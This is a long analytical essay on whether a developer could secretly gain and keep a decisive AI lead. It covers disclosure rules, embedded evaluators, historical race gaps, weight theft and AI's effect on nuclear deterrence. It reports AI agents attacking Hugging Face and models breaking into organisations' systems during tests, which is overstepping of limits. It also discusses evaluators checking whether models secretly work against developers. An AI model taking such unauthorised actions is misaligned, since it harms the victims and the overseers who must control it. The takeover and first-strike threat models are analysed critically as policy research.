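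None of this amounts to a secret intelligence explosion. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it the private report and let it publish the headline result. But the company held back the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a good reason, but a company hiding an intelligence explosion could give the same one.

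### What the companies had not noticed

A company may take a long time to disclose something because it doesn't yet know about it, not because it is hiding it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

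Other delays were longer and are harder to interpret. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Google confirmed a breach that dated from May, and OpenAI's access to an Australian government portal in June also became public. The dates of the incidents and announcements don't show when each company found out, so we can't tell from them whether the companies hid the incidents or didn't know about them.

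A court might force a developer to disclose its records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI may have to hand over records that show what it knew and when.

Companies can report only what they have measured, so they may fail to report an intelligence explosion because they don't know it is happening. METR's view of what might hold Anthropic back changed several times during the 11 weeks as more information arrived. A company whose progress was accelerating could sincerely deny for months that anything unusual was happening.

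### A classified government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would take charge of developing superhuman intelligence. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The government would not have to nationalise the companies outright. They might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

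His main reason is security. He thinks no private company can protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that only a government can provide the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection. He also thinks it would be reckless to leave a technology as powerful as a nuclear arsenal to a chief executive, and that only an elected government with courts and a military chain of command has a record of controlling such power. Finally, he doubts competing companies would slow down for safety at the critical moment.

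The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI at least as capable as people at every kind of thinking.

AI's importance to armies does not make such a project inevitable. Electricity, steel, computers and jet engines matter to armies too, yet private firms make most of these and sell them to governments. Governments usually keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI is a general input like electricity, the armed forces can buy it from companies and keep their own data and applications secret.

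Electricity is a weaker comparison for a model that can do almost any task as soon as someone copies its weights. The risk of theft gives governments a stronger motive to control AI development than they had with most earlier technologies, though they may recognise the risk too late, after several companies have similar models.

In late 2026, President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This runs counter to Aschenbrenner's prediction, but his deadline has not passed, and he expected the US government to act late and all at once, as it did over Covid.

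Neither proposed project would be strictly covert, because the commission published its recommendation and Aschenbrenner expects Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. Rivals would know that the project existed, and only its progress could be secret. A government could hide that progress much better than a company can, because it can classify the work and prosecute people who reveal it.

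### What developers have to disclose

American developers already have some legal duties, but these were not designed to detect an intelligence explosion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This last requirement is the closest existing rule to a duty to report internal deployment, but the summaries are confidential, and a tenfold speed-up in research would appear in one only if the developer had assessed it as a possible source of catastrophe.

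The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Leading models passed that amount years ago, so the Commission would learn little about the pace of research from another notification.

Financial law has so far produced a more revealing disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus and can face lawsuits if it leaves out something important. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, concluded from reading it that the company had already crossed the threshold. The essay on secret explosions discussed investors in terms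 of the difficulty of raising money, but Anthropic's filing suggests that a company may also have to tell them about the explosion. Private companies and governments have no such duty to the public.

The California law forbids developers to punish staff responsible for managing safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who reports that a company misled its investors can get a reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Scher notes that the SEC's whistleblower programme pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. He suggests a similar scheme for secret AI projects, with asylum for informants and their families. For now, an employee who knows only that research has become very fast may have neither a specific enough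 danger to report under the California law nor a fraud to report to the SEC.

Talking to an outside evaluator is riskier for an employee than going to the authorities. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that fear could deprive evaluators of their best source of information.

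### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which came from an earlier stage of development. Such testing would also miss any model a company never meant to release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord that includes outside evaluation, but all these commitments are voluntary.

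Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic has also appointed Accenture, a consultancy it will pay directly and already does other business with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial ties of that kind.

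Evaluators' right to publish has been harder to agree on than their access. People told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

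OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Agreed length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, including during internal use | Four months, with six people |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training, and the systems that monitor models | Not stated |
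| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |

None of the four is tasked with measuring how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, as METR did at Anthropic. An assessor might still notice that an unreleased model was far better than the public ones, but it might not be free to publish that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

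Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of Altman's promise of access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), pointing out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that they can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The terms are still better than those in the summer, when the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

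Compulsory inspection would be harder to evade. Scher gives the example of the American nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power station since 1978, whether or not the owner wants them. AI evaluators come by invitation, and a company hiding an intelligence explosion could stop inviting them. But if it had let outsiders publish reports for a year or two, rivals would notice when the reports stopped, as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers.

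## How long would the lead last?

Rivals working on the same problem could steal a developer's models or methods, imitate the products it sells, or make the same discoveries on their own. Secrecy helps against theft and imitation, but even perfect secrecy can't stop independent discovery.

### Gaps in past races

Bostrom looked at earlier technology races and, according to KatjaGrace, found that the front-runner usually led by a few months to a few years. The leads in races between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly fall within that range.

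| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

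Some of these gaps depend on what counts as catching up. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but the first American in space did not, and no American did until February 1962. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable design until November 1955.

Bostrom compared the leading project's head start with the length of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition takes days or weeks and the leader is several months ahead, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

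For a tenfold speed-up, Chan and colleagues calculated 17 months, which falls in this uncertain middle. If a rival automated its research four months after the leader, both would be in the transition for 13 of those months.

The leader could still pull far ahead, because each doubling of software efficiency is quicker than the last. By the end of the 17 months, the leader would have completed nine doublings, while a rival four months behind would have completed between four and five. The leader's software would then be about 24 times as efficient as the rival's, whereas the same four-month gap at the start made it less than twice as efficient. This assumes that the rival follows the same path and learns nothing from the leader.

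Hanson doubted that one project would get so far ahead. KatjaGrace quotes his view, based on nine years as an AI researcher, that "overall architecture matters a lot less than getting lots of detail right". In his experience, researchers mostly rediscovered variations on earlier designs. If progress consists of many small improvements, no single improvement gives its owner a large lead, and rivals can learn some from leaks and find others themselves.

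The public training contest that METR used to test AI models fits Hanson's description, since its 82 improvements sped up training by an average of only about 4 per cent each. But a lead built from many small improvements could probably survive a few leaks, because a rival that learned ten average ones would train only about 1.5 times as fast. A lead that depended on one brilliant idea would be easier to lose, since a single conversation could reveal the idea.

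### Why a few months might be enough

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden intelligence explosion. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, the best warships of one generation could sink whole fleets of the previous one. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would match a 30-year lead. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

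If AI research is moving at ten times its normal pace, a developer with a four-month lead is ahead by forty months of normal progress, or more than three years. For a four-month lead to be worth 30 years, research would have to move at 90 times its normal pace.

Nobody gained such a lead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to stop its new machinery from leaving the country, but spies and emigrants took the designs abroad. Kokotajlo thought AI could be different, because those spies had decades to work and an entire economy to steal from, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation and would need to do so only for months or years. He also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because spies would still have to recruit people and work their way into organisations. He put the chance that a soft takeoff would allow one project to gain a decisive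 advantage at 30 per cent or more.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explains that he changed his mind after realizing he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.) Readers had disputed whether the lead would last, but he says none of them noticed this error.

Suppose two companies each gain 30 useful ideas a month, and the leader has 120 that its rival lacks. The rival needs four months to catch up to where the leader is today. Now suppose published research makes both companies ten times as fast. The rival still lacks 120 ideas but gains 300 a month, so it needs only 12 days. To remain four months ahead, the leader would need 1,200 secret ideas.

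If each company instead speeds up because of its own secret work, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. It raises their speed without adding much to the distance between them, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

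The table shows what happens to a four-month lead when both companies become ten times as fast.

| Growth in the leader's stock of secret ideas | Lead in time | Lead measured in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| None, because all the extra speed comes from published research | 12 days | 4 months |
| Threefold | About 5 weeks | 12 months |
| Tenfold, because all the extra speed comes from each company's own work | 4 months | 40 months |

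The forty-month example and the 24-fold gap in software efficiency therefore hold only in the bottom row. Kokotajlo's own example is close to the top row: the leader makes a tenth of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

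A small hidden project that relies on other people's papers would also be near the top row. A large company that publishes little and whose own AI systems do most of its research would be nearer the bottom. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, addresses this second case. It warns that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research, and argues that chips and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude. But if the next company automates its research soon afterwards, the lead in time stays about the same even while the lead in capability grows.

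Kokotajlo still holds part of his conclusion. He thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead, though he offers no calculation for that figure. When a reader pointed out that society might not speed up as much as technology, which would make secrets easier to keep, he agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

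Another reader asked whether a lead in ideas might matter more than a lead in time. If so, the correction would weaken Kokotajlo's argument less, because the leader in his model never loses its extra ideas. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He suggested checking whether the number of years a country needed to be ahead had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced each year, but he knew of no such data.

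### Could the followers work together?

Even if no single rival could catch the leader, several might do so by pooling their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult. A country can join a trade embargo by refusing to sell, but researchers pooling their work have to talk to each other, often in person. They would also have to hide their results from the leader, which could otherwise combine them with its own, and the more companies and countries joined, the more people might leak. The second- to tenth-strongest countries also rarely unite against the strongest, so he expected two or three alliances of similar strength instead of one that included everyone but the leader.

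Christiano disagreed. He thought AI progress depends mainly on computing power, energy, data and other software, not on a few brilliant people talking to each other. Companies can buy and sell those things. A company that sells its technology can use the money to buy more chips and other companies' inventions, while one that sells nothing has less to spend each year. In a fast-growing economy, the second company would soon be poor by comparison.

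The enormous spending on data centres since then supports Christiano's view that computing power is important. His argument is weaker for a government, which could tax the growing economy to fund a project that sells nothing. He accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but thought a company was unlikely to do so.

A company may be able to sell access to a technology while keeping its workings secret. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Google makes money from its search engine without revealing how it works. AI companies now do much the same when they let customers use a model but keep its weights secret. How well this protects a lead depends on how much rivals can learn from using the product.

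### How far behind are today's followers?

The leading companies are very close together, at least in their public models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came out within a month of each other in February and March 2026. They scored within one and a half points of each other on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in any one score. If the race had ended that spring, the lead over the next project might have been a few weeks, or too small to measure.

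Most estimates of the gap cover a different group of followers, the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these developers are Chinese. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

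The measured lag depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the lag on Epoch AI's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The newsletter warns that such comparisons are incomplete because testers use simple, standard software, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools.

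A lag of four months means that closed models reached the follower's present level four months ago. The follower won't necessarily reach the leader's present level in another four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 51 on another index of AI ability. It matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI similarly compares its average gap of eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

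The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, which matter more to military power than most of the skills measured by a general index. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

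AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cautions that the narrower gap doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those closed models appeared in April 2026 with some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had seen.

A new Chinese model, Kimi K3, soon gave early evidence about the lag. It was better than GLM-5.2, but a joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found it significantly below the most recent leading models. The lag may have narrowed only because AISI measured it against models from before the April jump.

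Followers caught up with earlier jumps at very different speeds. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. But OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek produced a capable open-weight model of the same kind only four months later, even though OpenAI hadn't published its method. Knowing that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek, much as Soviet scientists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. A project that released nothing would not give its rivals that help.

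These lags also leave out models that companies haven't released. If Anthropic keeps its best model private for four months, and an open-weight developer is four months behind the best public models, that developer could be about eight months behind Anthropic's best. But followers have unreleased models too, and nobody outside the companies can compare them all. So public tests can't show whether any company already has a private lead over its closest rival.

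### Copying a model by questioning it

A follower can also send a rival's model large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The follower doesn't need to break in, and it can skip much of the trial and error that produced the original. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, report that researchers have extracted whole pieces of one of OpenAI's models just by querying it.

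Distillation copies some skills better than others. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. One possible reason is that American companies limit the help their models give hackers, so a rival can collect few good examples of that skill. An imitator also gets little beyond what the original model can do, so distillation is more useful for narrowing a lead than for overtaking the leader.

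Rivals can train on a model's answers only if they have access to the model. A project that used its best system only internally would deny them those answers, so its lead might last longer than the gap between today's commercial products suggests, provided that nobody stole the weights.

### Can a developer protect its weights?

A rival that stole the weights would get the result of all the leader's small improvements at once, but not the leader's training methods, failed experiments or chips.

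Tschirhart and Stockton describe five security levels defined by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the world's best state espionage groups. Such a group may have more than a thousand staff and spend years on one target. It can hack computers, recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery, or learn about a model from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, thinks that a Manhattan Project for AI would need the highest level.

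To reach it, a developer would have to put its most sensitive computers in guarded buildings with no connection to the outside world and check where every component came from. It would also have to investigate its staff and monitor them continuously. Nevo says most employees could avoid the strictest rules because few need to read the full weights. The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, so a developer can also make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves the building.

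These measures would suit a small hidden team better than a company with millions of customers. Nevo says there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. But strict security could slow the leader down. Background checks can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, which could make many of them hard for an American project to clear. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota.

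The most alarming assessment comes from Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they state that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. They conclude that the United States has no lead until the laboratories are secure.

The report draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals and staff of leading AI companies. According to insiders interviewed for an earlier investigation by the same team, foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said colleagues joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab". Most of these sources are unnamed and parts of the report are blacked out, so outsiders can't check the most serious claims.

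The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are more limited. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and hackers working for the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' data. These cases show that China tries to spy on American technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has stolen the weights of a leading model. "Penetrated" could also mean anything from having one informant in an office to getting a copy of every new model.

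Chinese models still lag behind American ones, which is some evidence against regular, large-scale theft. If Chinese companies received the weights of every leading American model soon after training, they should be able to match those models without a delay of months. But the Chinese government might keep stolen models to itself, or its companies might lack the chips to run them widely. Harris and Harris also describe a plan that would not show up in today's test scores. China would wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, sabotage the laboratory and let its own companies finish the work.

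There is much better evidence that China has some access to American laboratories than that it already has their best models. To keep its lead, a developer would have to stop a determined state from getting its model's weights during the few months when they mattered most, and no company has shown that it can do this.

A thief would also need to act quickly or steal repeatedly, because weights go out of date faster and faster during the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation. A rival that stole the weights and then improved them as fast as the leader did, staying one month behind, would finish with software about 3.5 times less efficient than the leader's, compared with 24 times for a rival four months behind. The rival would need about as many chips as the leader to stay only one month behind.

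## Would the lead be decisive?

A developer could guard its model weights, stay a year ahead of every rival and still be unable to make those rivals obey. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the strongest of them could probably retaliate even after an attack, which is known as second-strike capability. Unless the leading party can remove that capability, it could get its own cities destroyed by invading such a country or threatening its government.

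Horowitz (2026), a political scientist, writes that the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on second strikes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply this to the AI race and conclude that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner won't rule the world. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.)

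Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, examined this question weapon by weapon in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They think a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. An attacker could overcome this limit by destroying the rival's nuclear weapons before launch, blocking the launch order, or shooting down the missiles.

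### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. The search area is tens of millions of square miles. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could lose most of its large cities.

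AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that can sometimes see a submarine's wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in detail that this could work. It proposes adding satellites that measure depth with laser pulses, which in clear weather might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would then have to follow it.

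Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that anyone could make the ocean transparent in this way. Most underwater drones can't stay out for long or communicate far without being detected. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them, and the rival could also confuse sensors by playing recordings of submarines. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean, so the US Navy tracked them well during parts of the Cold War, but never well enough to destroy them all at once.

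Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and radar satellites work at night and through cloud. But the defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster.

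An attacker would have to succeed against all these targets within minutes. The table shows how hard that would be if the chance of success were the same for each target and independent of the other outcomes.

| Chance of destroying each hidden target | Chance of destroying all of 10 | Chance of destroying all of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | Practically zero |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | Under 1 per cent |
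| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

In reality the chances wouldn't be independent. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find its sister ships, which would make complete success more likely than the table shows. But a decoy that fools the sensor once could fool it every time, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole attack to find out.

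Some of the preparation could stay secret. If a state used better AI to analyse images and signals it already collects, a rival would see no change, and Winter-Levy thinks this could create a dangerous advantage without warning. Tracking submarines, however, would also require many new satellites, drones and seabed sensors. These would take years to build, and rivals would see the satellites being launched. The United States plans to launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028.

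### Hacking the chain of command

A cyber attack would need far less construction. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to give an attacker outright control of a rival's warning systems, but might find software flaws that let the attacker confuse or delay them. That could matter because many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land.

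American nuclear command uses more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count, and about 250 according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. These systems use different software and radio frequencies, and some hardly use digital technology. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves aren't connected to networks.

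A country's forces might still retaliate after losing all contact with their government. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still has it.

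A cyber attack would be more useful for gaining time during a wider attack than for disarming a rival on its own. The attacker could prepare it in secret, perhaps within months, but could not test it on the real network without appearing to start a war. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as their knowledge of some of the world's best-protected systems. Staying inside those systems for long would also risk discovery.

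### Shooting down the missiles

Missile defence would require the most construction. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

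Pimpale suggests putting tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit in advance, as in Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s that proved too expensive. Nobody could launch that many without being noticed by rivals, who could then find ways around the interceptors. Russia, for example, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles underwater.

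An imperfect missile defence can still make a first strike more tempting. If a rival had 300 missiles and 30 survived the strike, a defence that stopped nine in ten would let three through. Most academic specialists would still call that a catastrophe that deters any sane leader, but American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Engineers can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much destruction a particular leader would accept.

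### New weapons

Aschenbrenner expects a superintelligence to find a rival's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Building one billion drones in a year would mean making 2.7 million a day, nearly as many as the world's daily output of smartphones. The project would also need minerals, motors, batteries and a way to get the drones to submarines far out at sea. Although it could keep the weapon's design secret, it could hardly hide manufacturing on this scale.

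More accurate missiles would be easier to build in secret, though not to test. Cold War planners used very large warheads because their missiles often missed by a long way, and the fallout from an attack on missile silos would have killed tens of millions of people. Pimpale cites work suggesting that missiles accurate to within a few metres could use much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. Fewer expected deaths would weaken a leader's moral reasons for not attacking. But an attacker would need test flights to trust that accuracy, and other countries watch missile tests.

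Biological weapons need less space, as Biopreparat showed, and could kill a great many people. But they wouldn't prevent retaliation, because submarine crews at sea could still fire after an epidemic began at home. The molecular factories in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario would avoid much of the delay of ordinary construction, but nobody has built one, so estimates of how long the first would take have no good basis.

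### Persuasion

A superhumanly persuasive AI would need little new equipment. Its owner could test it on real people every day, which is impossible with a first strike. People would see its messages but might not know who had sent them. If persuasion worked well enough, it could be the fastest of these methods and the easiest to hide.

There is little evidence about how well superhuman persuasion would work. Winter-Levy calls the record of information operations, cyber attacks and sanctions against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed", and says even that is generous. But people wrote the messages in those operations, so their failures are weak evidence about a superhuman persuader. A bigger difficulty is that the AI would have to influence the few people who control the weapons, because persuading millions of citizens doesn't disarm a government. Those few people have bodyguards, advisers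 and good reasons to distrust strangers.

It seems more achievable for the AI to encourage a rival's officials to dismiss reports of the project or put off a decision. That would delay detection and help the project keep its lead, but the project would still need another way to dominate. The Modern War Institute also mentions deepfakes of people in the nuclear chain of command, which could cause confusion during an attack.

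### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also try to become so rich that nobody could compete. Suppose it produces about a quarter of the world's output, as the United States does, and wants to produce ten times as much as everyone else combined. Its output would have to grow thirtyfold relative to theirs. This would take about five years if its economy doubled every year while the others stood still. If it grew 10 per cent a year while the others grew 3 per cent, it would take more than fifty years.

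For a country's economy to double every year, its factories, mines and power stations would have to double as well as its software. No country could hide that, and none has grown nearly that fast. According to the Modern War Institute, technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than whether it had invented them.

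Wealth by itself doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence either. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as strong economically as North Korea but can't make it give up what it considers vital. Growth would matter mainly because it could pay for the satellites, drones and interceptors.

### The case for a decisive lead

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. If only one country had such AI, it could build every part of the system needed for such a strike at once, while its rivals still paid the old prices for their missiles and submarines.

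In his example, an interceptor costs 10 million dollars and a missile costs 1 million, so the side with the missiles can easily outspend the defence. The advantage would reverse if the interceptor cost 100,000 dollars, but that would require a hundredfold reduction. He forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than either.

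The accounts of two American rocket companies, which Pimpale uses to support his forecast, also suggest that even a tenfold reduction in costs would be difficult. Research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by between a half and two thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require the remaining costs, which include technicians, materials and parts, to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that parts could become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over 100,000 dollars but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

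A stronger argument is that science could outpace military planning. In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years ahead of where the Navy had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

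This example is an illustration, not a forecast, but it weakens one of the main reassurances, that missile submarines will remain reliable. Lalwani and Winter-Levy cite the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects them to remain so for at least another 20 years. If research moved ten times as fast, 20 years of scientific progress would take two. The attacker would still have to build the sensors, but the defender would have to build new submarines, which takes longer.

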